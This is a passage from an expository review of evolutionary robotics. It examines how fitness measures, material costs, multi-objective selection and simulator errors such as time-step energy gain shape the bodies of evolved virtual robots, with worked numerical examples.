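The effect is stronger in small grids. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality*, describe a 5-by-5 limit as standard for two-dimensional voxel robots. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, used the same limit, scored their robots on distance alone and allowed each one 5 to 25 voxels. In a grid this small, a robot with two legs and a back already touches most of the edges, so a square outline is weak evidence that robots could use more material without penalty.

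Even when material costs nothing, evolution does not always fill the grid, evidently because empty cells can be useful. In *Evolution Gym*, Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues (2022) rewarded two-dimensional robots for tasks such as crossing a soft bridge or climbing between two walls. Each body only had to be connected and contain some muscle. The bridge walkers evolved a large front foot. The climbers evolved leg-like structures, a long flat back that gripped the wall, and a hole in the middle of the body that helped them move.

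Those robots came from a direct encoding in which every voxel had a 10 per cent chance of changing at each mutation, so new holes kept appearing for selection to act on. The CPPN used by Cheney and colleagues instead starts as a very simple network and becomes more complex over the generations, and the simplest patterns it can produce are solid.

If the network output that decides whether a voxel exists is above its threshold everywhere, the body is a full cube. If that output depends only on the distance from the centre, which is one of the network's inputs, the body can be a ball like those Segert saw. When he removed that input and allowed only one type of mathematical function, his robots became more varied, and some were shaped like staircases. Bhatia and colleagues likewise suggest that this method favours simple networks and therefore regular bodies.

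A simple encoding can explain why a population starts with solid lumps, but not why the no-cost robots in the 2013 experiment ended with more voxels than the others. All four treatments used the same encoding and the same grid, and differed only in the penalty. The comparison of voxel numbers is therefore much better evidence of the penalty's effect than the scattered descriptions of cubes and balls.

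### Growth that does no harm

Bodies can also grow when extra material brings no benefit. The clearest case is in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, by the same three researchers as the Lamarckian study. Their robots consist of a head, rigid blocks and motorised joints, and the score is the distance a robot moves forward over rough ground in 30 seconds. A mutation can add or remove up to three modules.

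In preliminary experiments without a size limit, selection favored robots that had just gained modules, and their bodies kept growing. The researchers suspect that adding a module changes the body least. Removal can take a module from anywhere in the body, including the middle of a limb. They capped the robots at 20 modules, partly so that people could still build them.

Robots can grow larger over generations even if size never raises their score, provided that losing a module is more likely to leave them unable to compete than gaining one. Suppose that half of all mutations add one module and half remove one, and that half of the additions but only a fifth of the removals leave the robot able to compete. Out of 100 mutants, 25 larger robots and 10 smaller ones survive, with a net gain of 15 modules, or about 0.43 per survivor. After 100 such steps, a line of robots would be about 43 modules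 larger.

Larger robots should be faster than smaller ones if muscle adds force, but about as fast if growth is merely harmless. The similar speeds in the 2013 experiment fit harmless growth better, or at most a small advantage from muscle. But a mutation in a CPPN usually changes many voxels at once, so additions may not be as safe there as they are for modules. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the cage study, which also used a CPPN. Cheney and colleagues gave movement priority over size in that study because they assumed that a larger robot would be much easier to produce than one that moved better.

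Sometimes the mutation rule itself makes bodies grow. In *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology* (2022), mutations were slightly more likely to add a module than to remove one, because the researchers wanted the robots to grow. We can infer little about the fitness measure from large bodies in such a system.

Size limits also hide the effect of free material. *Quality and Diversity in Evolutionary Modular Robotics* (2020) capped bodies at 20 modules to prevent unbounded growth and keep them feasible to simulate. Robots published under such a cap can't show how large they would have grown without it. The most striking cases of unlimited growth probably appeared only in unpublished preliminary runs.

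### Robots that shed free material

Robots can evolve smaller bodies even when the fitness measure does not penalise material, as they did when Strgar and colleagues put no penalty on springs. Two studies of jointed robots found something similar. In *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021), robots lost passive bricks and limbs over the generations and gained motorised hinges. Many ended up as a single long limb, like a snake. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) reports that when robots evolved without a learning period, the best ones were made of hinges and had no bricks left. When each new robot could learn, the best bodies were more varied, and robots with more bricks and limbs also scored well.

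The fitness measure in these systems did not penalize bricks or hinges. Selection still removed bricks, because the robot had to drag them along, but it kept hinges because they could push. This is consistent with the idea that unpenalized muscle accumulates because it is useful, and it counts against any claim that evolution adds whatever parts are available.

Several causes probably combine to make the voxel robots solid and flat-sided. The encoding produces solid lumps from the start. On flat ground, a lump with a suitable pattern of muscle moves well enough, and without a penalty for material there is little selection pressure to hollow it out. The voxel grid makes the sides flat. How much each cause contributes is unknown, because the four treatments varied only the penalty.

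### Is a fast box cheating?

A longer trial would easily reveal the leaning tower's flaw, since it stops moving once it has fallen. A bulky robot that gallops across the floor keeps going, so a longer trial would only confirm that it's fast. Within the simulation, its muscles really do move it the distance measured.

If the designer intended speed, a fast box achieves it, so it isn't specification gaming by the definition of Krakovna and colleagues. But if the designer pictured a four-legged animal, the box meets both conditions given by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, because it scores highly and the designer did not intend it. Read literally, those conditions would count every surprising success as gaming, which seems too broad for robot bodies, because designers who use evolution usually want shapes that nobody would have thought of.

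Whether the no-cost measure ranks the three robots in the worked example correctly depends on the designer's purpose. If the designer wants distance, the ranking is correct and the 900-voxel robot should rank first. If the designer has to mould every voxel out of silicone and wants the most distance for the material, the last column of the table applies, and the no-cost measure ranks the robots in exactly the wrong order. It then omits something the designer cares about, as the specification for the 20-metre lens did.

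Cheney and colleagues don't describe their no-cost robots as a failure. They added material costs to see how different pressures would change the bodies, and they were pleased that the range of shapes grew with little loss of speed. They also asked several scientists to design robots by hand with the same materials, and none of those designs beat the evolved ones. These were good robots by the standard of speed, but the researchers also hoped for complex and natural-looking bodies, and distance alone doesn't reward either quality.

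It also matters whether the extra material raised the score. If a 900-voxel robot would travel just as far without 500 of its voxels, selection never favoured those voxels and only failed to remove them, so it would be a mistake to call them gaming. If they make the robot slightly faster, selection has favoured a lot of extra material for a little more speed, and a designer who cares about material has good reason to complain about the measure.

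An experiment could settle which of these happened by deleting voxels from the no-cost champions a few at a time and measuring the distance again. Cheney and colleagues archived all their evolved robots, data and source code, so somebody could still do this with the original bodies.

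## What changes when a cost or a bonus is added to the fitness measure?

To avoid bulky robots, a designer can make the fitness measure penalize material as well as reward distance. Researchers have also added terms for energy use, the number of limbs and the height of the head. Each added quantity is a new proxy and can fail in the same ways as the one it was meant to correct. For example, Krcah's revised measure of jumping produced even taller bodies. The result also depends on how the designer combines the added quantity with the original one.

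### Four ways to count size

In the voxel-cost example, the large robot had 900 voxels and travelled 4 body lengths, the medium one had 400 voxels and travelled 3, and the small one had 50 voxels and travelled 2. Suppose a fourth robot, a speck of 5 voxels, travels 0.3 body lengths. In the table, D is distance and V is the number of voxels.

| Method | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | D − w × V/100 | Large if w is below 0.2, medium up to 0.29, small up to 3.8, speck above that |
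| Division by size | D / V | Speck |
| Hard limit | D if V is at most 500, otherwise 0 | Medium |
| Separate objectives | Maximise D and minimise V | No single winner; all four survive |

In a weighted sum, w is the distance the designer would give up to save 100 voxels. Each of the four robots scores highest at some value of w, but the method can miss useful compromises. A robot with 600 voxels that travels 3.2 never scores highest, because either the large or the medium robot beats it at every value of w. Yet none of the four travels farther with fewer voxels.

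Dividing distance by body size needs no weight only because the formula already fixes the trade-off, so that halving the body raises the score as much as doubling the distance. Among small robots, this penalizes size much more than the multiplied penalty in the 2013 voxel experiment. Going from 50 voxels to 25 without losing speed doubles the score under division, but would have raised it by less than 3 per cent in the 2013 experiment.

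A hard limit doesn't affect a robot's score until the robot exceeds it. If the limit is 500 voxels, a robot with 501 scores zero even if it is by far the fastest, but using fewer than 500 earns no extra points.

The last method scores the two quantities separately. One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. The robots that no other robot dominates form the Pareto front, and the algorithm tries to preserve the whole front. The designer can then wait until choosing a robot from the front to decide how to weigh the two quantities, but the algorithm also preserves robots at the extremes that nobody would choose.

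### A head held high

Ventrella's virtual creatures, described in *Emergent Morphology*, show how sensitive a weighted sum can be. Each creature's head is the point where its first body segment begins. When Ventrella selected for locomotion alone, some populations swung their heads wildly to shift their centre of mass, and others used the head as an extra foot.

Ventrella added three terms to the locomotion score to encourage more realistic movement: a bonus for the head's average height during the trial, a penalty for the total length of the path the head traced, and a penalty for hitting the ground with the head. Ventrella kept the weight on locomotion constant and varied the other weights.

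If the penalty for head movement was too heavy, the population converged on immobility. Suppose the score is the distance travelled minus w times the length of the head's path, and a walker's head bobs so much that its path is three times as long as the distance. Once w exceeds one third, that walker scores below zero and loses to a creature that never moves, which scores zero. Even a perfectly steady head has to travel about as far as the body, so at any w above 1 no gait scores better than staying still.

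The height bonus produced upright bodies, some of them vaguely human. But they also had a large tail like a kangaroo's, which propped them up as a third leg while they walked. The creatures had no senses and could not correct their balance, so sustained walking on two legs was nearly impossible. Another population with the same bonus produced something like a six-legged horse that moved sideways.

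These creatures moved and held their heads up, so it would be unfair to call the tail a cheat. The bonus rewarded head height however a body achieved it. A designer who wanted human walking would need to give the creatures a sense of balance, which no weighting of head height could replace.

Ventrella had to adjust the penalties several times before the results were satisfactory. According to *Emergent Morphology*, the right proportions depend on how many ways the body can move, how long the trial lasts and how the physics works. A weight that suits one experiment may therefore not suit another.

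### Robots that save energy by not moving

*Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots* (Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues, 2021) treats speed and energy as separate objectives, partly because of the trouble with weights. Its robots consist of a core, passive bricks and motorised joints, and they move over flat ground powered by a simulated battery. At each time step, every joint drains the battery by its torque multiplied by its turning speed, with negative values ignored. The trial ends early if the battery runs out. The largest robots used about 12 units in a trial, so the researchers set the starting charge at 10 to make energy a constraint for them.

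Ten evolutionary runs had speed as the only objective, and ten had both speed and remaining charge. Each run had a population of 100 and lasted 100 generations. The two-objective runs used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that sorts designs by dominance. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one.

With energy included in the fitness measure, the robots had fewer joints on average, but their median speed was also considerably lower. Some robots on the front consisted only of bricks and could not move. They used no battery, so no other robot could beat them on that objective. The designer can ignore these robots at the end, but during the run they take up places in the population and pass on their genes. A minimum speed requirement would have excluded them.

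Rebolledo and colleagues hoped for robots that were smaller but just as fast, or the same size but faster. The evidence for smaller, equally fast robots is weak. Only 9 robots in the final generations of the energy runs exceeded 7 centimetres per second, compared with 91 in the speed-only runs. Those 9 had fewer joints on average (7.4 versus 8.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

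The evidence for the second outcome looks better at first, but selection against slow, large robots could explain it. Among robots with nine joints, those from the energy runs averaged 5.35 centimetres per second and those from the speed-only runs averaged 4.33, a significant difference. Rebolledo and colleagues suggest that the efficient robots gained by staying in the simulation longer. But the comparison is between 71 robots from the energy runs and 940 from the speed-only runs, where nearly the whole population had nine joints, including the poor movers. In the energy runs, a slow robot with nine joints would usually lose to a smaller robot that was no slower and used less charge. Large robots probably had to be fast to survive there, which would raise their average speed even if energy awareness did not improve any of the bodies.

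The researchers also set a hard limit of ten joints for the 940 robots, and almost every robot selected for speed alone ended up with nine.

Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, evolved voxel robots with three separate objectives, which were to maximise distance, minimise the number of voxels, and minimise the percentage of voxels that were muscle. The percentage stood in for energy use, but it is an awkward proxy. If a robot made of 100 muscle voxels gains 300 passive ones, the figure drops from 100 to 25 per cent, although the same 100 muscles are still working and now have more to carry. The robot's voxel count gets worse, but its better percentage can keep it on the Pareto front.

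Corucci and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own data, muscle percentage alone can make a robot that cannot walk look like a very efficient walker. They evolved robots on land from materials of five stiffnesses, with 15 runs of 5,000 generations for each stiffness. Robots made of the softest material could not walk. They covered a little distance only by sprawling and unfolding onto the ground, a soft version of the falling tower. When every robot is equally bad at moving, evolution can still improve the other objectives, for instance by adding passive material, which lowers the muscle percentage.

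Where the robots could walk, keeping the objectives separate revealed differences between materials that a single combined score would have hidden. On land, stiffer robots generally went further with a smaller share of muscle, and the two stiffest materials produced upright walkers. In water, the softest robots were the fastest on average and the stiffest used the least muscle, but intermediate stiffness seemed to give the best compromises between speed and muscle use.

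Full cubes were extremely common early in these runs, while many of the later land robots had legs. Because every run included the cost on voxels, this change could have come from the cost hollowing out the bodies or, equally, from selection for walking.

### Why does selection for speed produce snakes?

Most of the mobile robots that Rebolledo and colleagues evolved were long and thin like snakes, whether or not the fitness measure included energy use. The faster ones moved by rolling about their long axis. *The Effects of the Environment and Linear Actuators on Robot Morphologies* (2022) reports the same shape in most robots evolved to travel in a set direction on a plain. A designer who expects legs might suspect that something has gone wrong.

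The encoding may be one reason snake-like robots evolve. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, describe how their group investigated this. They first selected robots only for having unusual bodies, with no reward for movement. The search still tended to produce robots with one or two limbs, so snakes were easy for it to find. When the researchers then selected for performance on a task, they got snakes again, and could not tell whether snakes were good at the task or just easy to find.

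Researchers added bonuses for diverse bodies and for growing limbs. *Effects of Selection Preferences on Evolved Robot Morphologies and Behaviors* (Miras, Haasdijk and colleagues, 2018) compared selection for novelty, speed, number of limbs and combinations of these. According to the 2020 account, the populations with added bonuses became diverse and many-limbed but performed worse. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* instead describes a penalty on the snake-like trait, and it also reports that the robots had more limbs and were much slower. A bonus for many limbs and a penalty for few have much the same effect on selection, so the two accounts may describe the same experiment.

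Miras and her co-authors conclude that the snake was probably a better strategy for this task in their system. Rolling is efficient on a flat floor, and nothing in the task required legs. If so, the bonus replaced a good solution with a worse one because the worse one looked more like an animal.

The loss of speed is weaker evidence than it seems that legs are worse than rolling. Adding any second term to the fitness measure weakens selection for speed, so the robots would probably have been slower even if legs were as good as rolling. Robots with more limbs also need better coordination. A fairer test would fix the number of limbs and put the same effort into improving the speed of both kinds of body.

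Some evidence suggests that coordination matters. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that could learn evolved more limbs relative to their size over the generations, while those that could not learn evolved fewer. Part of the snake's advantage may be that it moves fairly well even with a poor controller.

*Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (Li, Kong and Kriegman, 2024) evolved soft bodies around jointed internal skeletons. Each generation had 64 designs that shared a single controller, which was trained for 20 rounds before the algorithm compared the designs' best performances. On flat ground, selection for travel alone produced snake-like bodies. When the fitness measure also rewarded robots for lifting themselves off the ground, the bodies became less snake-like and had more joints.

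The basic reward already penalized immobility. Ten times per second, the robot received a large penalty if it had barely moved since the last check. It was also rewarded for continuing in whatever direction it had started, because a reward for moving in one fixed direction could discard a good walker that happened to set off the wrong way.

The effect of a bonus for limbs also depends on what counts as a limb. The gait-learning study counts every module, apart from the core, that is attached to the body by only one face. By that definition, a single brick on the side of a snake-shaped robot is a limb. If a fitness bonus used the same definition, a robot could earn it with stubs that never touched the ground.

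### Banning the roll

Rolling also appears in other kinds of robot. *Using evolution to design modular robots* reports that few of its best robots were symmetrical and attributes this to their tendency to move mainly by rolling over. Some researchers prefer to forbid rolling.

Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots*, combined such a ban with division by size. Each robot had 48 muscle voxels in a 4 by 4 by 3 block. Evolution couldn't add or remove voxels, but it could change the width of each one to between 0.25 and 1.75 times the standard. The score was the distance the robot moved in 8 seconds divided by its volume. Because some robots grew or shrank during the trial, each small step was divided by the volume at that moment, and the results were added up. A robot of volume 48 that moved 48 units scored the same as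 one of volume 12 that moved 12.

The formula strongly favours small bodies, but the simulator limits this advantage by giving small voxels a shorter muscle stroke, down to no stroke at all at the minimum width. The researchers introduced this rule to keep the simulation stable, because the opposite sides of a small voxel could otherwise pass through each other. If distance is proportional to the stroke, the rule makes three eighths of the standard width the best size. Shrinking every voxel to that width would cut the stroke to a sixth but the volume to about a nineteenth, so the score would roughly triple. Shrinking further would lower the score again.

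Kriegman and colleagues wanted to prevent a rolling ball from dominating "more interesting gaits", so their program ended the trial and gave a robot a score of zero if it rolled onto its top layer.

*How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2017) allowed rolling and scored robots by distance in body lengths. The walkers trotted or galloped at less than one body length per second, while the rollers reached five or six. Rolling evolved in 25 of 30 runs when bodies and controllers could change gradually during the trial, and in 6 of 30 when they stayed fixed. The fivefold difference in speed is large, but the two papers are not a controlled test of the ban, because the later one also let the controller evolve and ran for 10,000 generations instead of 2,000.

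The rollers were also less fragile. The researchers made 1,000 random changes in a row to each champion's controller. The fast rollers that had evolved with changing bodies kept most of their ability to move, whereas walkers usually stopped moving after the first change.

In the runs with changing bodies, rolling evolved from falling over. A robot that toppled early in the trial could no longer walk, but one that dived forward in the last moments gained about one body length. Its descendants fell a little earlier and rolled further, until the champions rolled from the start of the trial. Sims removed the same dive from his walkers. Here it led to the fastest gait in the experiment, and a penalty for falling would have blocked that path.

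Like the fast box, a rolling robot really does travel, so it isn't gaming a measure of distance. A designer has good reason to forbid rolling if the robot has to carry a camera or a tray. The researchers who banned it in 2017 did so because they were studying how bodies develop and wanted gaits that interested them, not because the robot had anything to carry. That is a reasonable aim for a study, but it gives little reason to think rolling is a bad way to move.

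### The same cost on different ground

The effect of a cost also depends on where the robot has to move. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (2014), Auerbach and Bongard put a cost on complex body shapes. Robots in complex environments evolved more complex bodies than robots in a simple one, presumably because the benefit of extra complexity outweighed the cost there. In *The Cost of Complexity in Robot Bodies* (2019), Nagar, Furman and Nitschke ask when complex bodies can evolve under such a cost without doing their task less well. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben point out, however, that a complexity score gives no clear picture of recognisable traits, such as how many limbs a robot has.

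The clearest example of a cost acting differently in different places concerns a single part of a robot. Collins and Howard (2018), in *Towards the Targeted Environment-Specific Evolution of Robot Components*, evolved the lower leg of an existing six-legged robot for soil, loose gravel and a fluid like water. The controller was fixed and always commanded the same 3-second stride, so a leg could not save effort by staying still. In each environment they ran evolution ten times, with 20 legs per generation for 100 generations. The score, which evolution tried to make as low as possible, was

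T × (1 + δ/5)

where T is the average torque the leg's motors needed and δ is the percentage of the leg's voxel grid that was full.

The best soil legs were thin, averaging 425 voxels, while the best gravel legs averaged 2,071. Collins and Howard explain that a leg can't sink into the soil, so the material term had more influence on soil. A thin leg sinks into gravel, and the motors have to drag it through the stones.

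The material term multiplies the torque, so its proportional effect is the same on every surface, but the extra torque a thin leg needs varies with the surface. The soil legs filled about 5 per cent of the grid's 8,192 positions and the gravel legs about 25 per cent. With δ in percentage points, the bracketed term is about 2 for a soil leg and 6 for a gravel leg. A leg as thin as the soil legs therefore scores better than one as thick as the gravel legs if it needs less than three times the torque.

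The researchers also tested each leg on the other surfaces, and dividing the material term out of those scores gives a rough estimate of relative torque. Lower scores are better. On gravel, the thin legs evolved for soil scored 117.0 and the thick legs evolved for gravel scored 8.1, which suggests that the thin legs needed around forty times as much torque. On soil, the thin legs scored 0.090 and the thick legs 0.140, but the thin legs still seem to have needed nearly twice as much torque. If so, the soil legs were thin only because the formula penalized material, and a designer who cared mainly about energy should have preferred the thick legs on both surfaces.

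That conclusion depends on the units of δ. If the program used a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of a percentage, the material term could add at most 20 per cent to the score, and the thin legs would have won on soil because they needed less torque. Collins and Howard call δ a percentage, and their explanation of the thin legs fits a percentage better than a fraction.

The legs that evolved in fluid were bulky, though the researchers had expected thin, streamlined ones. The researchers suggest that evolution may have settled too early on a bulky design, or that dragging a large flat surface through the fluid was easier than it looks.

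Before simulating a leg, the program also estimated whether it would break under load, and rejected any leg whose top and bottom separated. Neither torque nor material measures strength, so without this check the leg that scored best on soil might have been one that broke on its first step.

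## How do bodies evolve to exploit errors in the simulator?

The towers, bulky robots and rollers all moved in ways a real body could. Other evolved bodies, called simulator exploits, get their scores from motion that the simulator calculates wrongly.

### How one time step can add energy

A simulator calculates the forces at one instant and uses them to update every velocity and position for the next, a short time step later. It checks nothing in between, so a foot just above the floor at one instant can be well below it at the next. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Contact Models in Robotics* that simulators of this kind can avoid such overlaps only with extra calculations that take a lot of computing time. Most of them let the overlap happen and then push the foot back out.

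A common rule treats the floor as a stiff spring. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, give the simplest version, in which the upward force is the stiffness multiplied by the depth. Suppose a 1-kilogram block moves down at 1 metre per second onto a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. Ignoring gravity, a real spring would stop the block at a depth of 10 millimetres and send it back up at 1 metre per second. A simulator with a time step of 20 milliseconds gives a different result if the block starts 1 millimetre above the floor:

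1. The block isn't touching the floor yet, so no force acts on it. It moves down 20 millimetres and ends up 19 millimetres below the surface.
2. The program now detects the overlap and calculates an upward force of 10,000 × 0.019 = 190 newtons.
3. It applies this force for the whole step, which changes the velocity by 190 × 0.02 / 1 = 3.8 metres per second. The block was moving down at 1 metre per second and now moves up at 2.8.
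4. At that speed it rises 56 millimetres and ends the step 37 millimetres above the floor.

The block arrived with 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and left with 3.9. A real spring would have pushed less as the block rose, but the program kept the force at 190 newtons for the whole time step. The result depends on the length of the time step and on where the block starts.

| Time step | Starting height | Greatest depth | Speed on leaving | Energy on leaving |
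|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 1 mm | 19 mm | 2.8 m/s | 3.9 J |
| 20 ms | 12 mm | 8 mm | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 J |
| 10 ms | 1 mm | 10 mm | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 J |

With the long step, the block can gain or lose energy depending on when it lands. A robot's shape and rhythm determine when its parts land, so selection can favour bodies whose parts land at the moments that add energy.

Sliding can also add energy. Two widely used simulators, MuJoCo and Drake, simplify contact so that the floor pushes on a sliding object before the two touch. The gap between them equals the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a foot sliding at 1 metre per second floats 0.4 millimetres above the floor if the time step is 1 millisecond, and 8 millimetres if the step is 20 milliseconds. When Le Lidec and colleagues tested this contact model on a sliding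 cube, the cube began to bounce.

Choosing a safe time step is hard because, as Kurtz and Castro point out, it depends on factors such as object size and contact stiffness. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey that compares physics engines, found no engine paper that states a default time step. A researcher who evolves only a controller can adjust the step to suit one body. When the bodies evolve too, the same settings have to work for thousands of bodies that nobody has seen yet.

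### Sims's twitching swimmers

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims first used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. It worked well for typical movements, but errors could build up in fast ones. Some of his swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight swinging on a frictionless spring shows why fast movements are worse. In its basic form, the Euler method assumes that the velocity and force at the start of a step stay the same until its end, so the weight always overshoots a little. Each step multiplies the weight's energy by

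1 + (2π × frequency × time step)²

With a time step of 1 millisecond, a weight that swings once per second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second. At ten swings per second, its energy grows about fiftyfold each second. Drag would remove some of this energy from a swimmer, but a swimmer that twitched fast enough could still gain more energy than it lost.

Small parts can twitch faster because they are light. In Sims's system, the larger of two connected blocks determined the strength of their joint, so halving a small block's length, width and height could cut its mass to an eighth without weakening the joint.

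Sims's 1994 system used a more accurate integrator, a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step. As Kurtz and Castro explain, such methods calculate each step in two ways, one more accurate than the other, and use the difference to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, the program rejects the step and tries a shorter one. With a fifth-order error estimate, for example, an error 32 times the permitted size halves the step.

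The twitching swimmers therefore seem to belong to an earlier version of the simulator. The published swimmers, many of which paddled or wagged their tails, came from a version in which twitching would have gained much less. But limiting the error in each step doesn't remove it completely, and Sims still expected his creatures to find any remaining energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

A better integrator doesn't fix errors in the collision code either. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures triggered an error by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which threw the creatures into the air. This exploit depended on the body as well as the movement, since the two corners had to be able to meet. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the faulty calculation. Sims's published system shortened a time step whenever parts would otherwise overlap too far, which may have been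 part of the fix.

### Robots with only a few voxels

The clearest case of an exploit changing the body comes from Cheney's work on soft robots. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator saved computing time by estimating the longest time step it could use for each robot. It treated robots with fewer voxels as more stable and gave them longer steps.

The robots evolved to have only a few voxels, which made the simulator's time steps so long that the lowest voxels entered the ground between steps without the program detecting a collision. The physics engine then pushed the voxels up to correct the overlap, which gave the robots energy that their muscles had not supplied. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an upward push produced sideways travel, but an uneven body would probably land on one side first and tip a little with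 each bounce.

The researchers made three changes to the system:

- They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They adjusted the calculation of the time step so that voxels would sink into the ground less.

Damping makes the contact force depend on speed as well as depth. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) gives a typical formula:

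force = stiffness × depth × (1 + b × sinking speed)

Here b sets the amount of damping, and the sinking speed is negative when the object is rising. The floor therefore pushes harder while the object sinks than while it rises, so the object leaves with less energy than it had when it landed.

Damping works only if the program calculates the force while the object is rising as well as while it is sinking. In the 20-millisecond example, the program calculated the force just once, when the block was still moving down. Adding damping with b at 0.5 seconds per metre would raise that force from 190 to 285 newtons, and the block would leave at 4.7 metres per second instead of 2.8. Damping can make the error worse if the step is too long and the simulator uses the speed from the start of the step. Changing the time step addresses the cause more directly. Raising the minimum size prevents the exploit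 by excluding the bodies that used it, but it also excludes any small robots that might have moved without it.

Cheney co-wrote the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so this account is first-hand. The account doesn't include how many runs produced these robots or how fast they moved. The methods section of the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues mentions neither the exploit nor the changes.

Evolution favoured tiny bodies here because each extra voxel shortened the time step that provided the free energy. In the 2013 cost experiment, by contrast, robots had more voxels when material was free. In both cases, the size of the robots changed even though the fitness measure did not reward size.

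Like the time-step exploit, a penalty on voxels would favour small robots, which this simulator handled worst. A designer who added the penalty and got small, fast robots might think the penalty had produced an efficient design.

### Filtering out unstable robots

Strgar and colleagues had a related problem with their spring robots, in which unstable mechanics could produce large artificial displacements. Their program discarded any robot whose score became infinite or undefined during training. It also discarded robots whose scores changed sharply from one training step to the next, because the team had found that such changes often meant the mechanics were unstable.

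The filter removed an average of 0.20 per cent of the robots in each run. A run tested about 10 million designs, so the filter removed around 20,000 robots, twice the size of the population. Without it, robots with very large false scores could have replaced all the others.

Testing a small random sample can easily miss such robots. *Panini* (2026), which generates robot bodies from a set of grammar rules, reports no numerical failures in 100 random eight-limbed bodies. Its simulator uses damped joints, extra joint inertia and a stable integrator, which may well have prevented such failures. But if 0.2 per cent of the eight-limbed bodies the grammar can produce were unstable, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 82 per cent of the time.

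The filter used by Strgar and colleagues can also miss exploits, because it depends on sudden changes. A robot that gained a little false energy at every time step could improve smoothly during training and pass.

The ground contact model stopped each mass when it reached the floor. On flat ground, this kept the mass from sinking in and being thrown out, but it was also the no-slip condition that held the feet of the leaning towers in place.

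Strgar and colleagues thought this friction model might be acceptable on flat ground but called it "wildly inaccurate" elsewhere, because it let robots move like geckos across vertical and upside-down surfaces. For rugged terrain, they made friction proportional to the foot's speed into the surface or its speed along the surface, whichever was smaller, so a foot that brushed past a wall would get little grip.

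Robots on rugged terrain often evolved two legs instead of the three or four common on flat ground. The terrain and the friction model changed together, so this comparison can't show which one affected the number of legs.

### Swimmers shaped like plates

Simplified physics can also favour a particular body without any sudden release of energy. In *Physics-Based Sphere Packing for Lagrangian Mesh Morphing*, Lin and Lipson (2026) designed soft swimmers by calculating how small changes to the body would affect the distance travelled. Like evolution, this gradient method improves a body according to its score in a simulator.

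The simulator divides the swimmer's surface into triangles and calculates the drag on each one separately. A triangle that moves face-on meets six times as much resistance as one that slides along its own plane. This difference lets a tilted surface produce forward thrust as it sweeps sideways, which it could not do if the drag were equal in both directions. For example, if a flat plate meets 1 unit of drag edge-on, it meets 6 units face-on at the same speed. When the plate is tilted by 45 degrees and sweeps sideways at that speed, the water pushes it forward with 2.5 units of force and resists the sweep with 3.5. The thrust grows with the plate's area, so broad surfaces give swimmers an advantage in this model.

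Each swimmer started as a capsule. When its muscles bent it up and down, the best method flattened it until its height was about 0.3 times its width. When they bent it from side to side, the height became 3.5 to 4 times the width. Methods that used information only from the body's surface changed the shape less, to a height of 0.65 to 0.74 times the width in up-and-down swimming, and their swimmers did not travel as far. Lin and Lipson write that their method led to "the broad plates that the drag model rewards".

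They don't call these plates an exploit, and there is a case for accepting them because real water also resists a plate more when it moves face-on, which is why paddles and many fish tails are broad. But the simulated water doesn't move, so one part of the swimmer can't disturb the flow around another. The factor of six also stays the same for every shape and speed. Without a test in real water or a more detailed simulation, it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

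The details of the model also seem to matter. When Lin and Lipson rebuilt their swimmers from voxels, with the same gait and objective, the scores fell by 32 to 63 per cent. A voxel surface has steps where the original was smooth, so the faces on which the program calculates drag point in different directions. The internal mechanics changed too, so the drop doesn't measure the drag error alone.

### Why these bodies fail when built

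All simulations have a reality gap, but it matters most for bodies that move because of a simulator error. In simulation, a few-voxel robot can sink into the floor undetected and get pushed upwards. On a real floor, it would expand and contract, perhaps without going anywhere. It would also have no legs to use instead, because the exploit favoured robots with almost no body.

A body that moves by ordinary mechanics can still work when built, even if the simulation was less accurate. Strgar and colleagues built one of their evolved designs and reproduced its simulated gait by switching the muscles on and off manually. In five muscle cycles, the robot moved 0.6 body lengths in simulation and 0.8 in reality. When the researchers replaced one muscle with a passive spring, the robot could no longer travel. After they added 9 grams to the front, it moved backwards.

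These tests suggest that the evolved arrangement of muscles caused the movement. But the result comes from a single robot, which was chosen because it was easy to manufacture and was evolved with at most two muscles in a small grid. It doesn't show how often an evolved body would work outside the simulator.

Simulators are especially likely to make errors on some bodies, such as those whose parts differ greatly in mass. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1,000-kilogram cube on top of a 1-gram cube, and several common methods failed to find accurate contact forces. Few engineers would design a robot with such a mass ratio, but an evolutionary algorithm can produce one if the encoding allows it.

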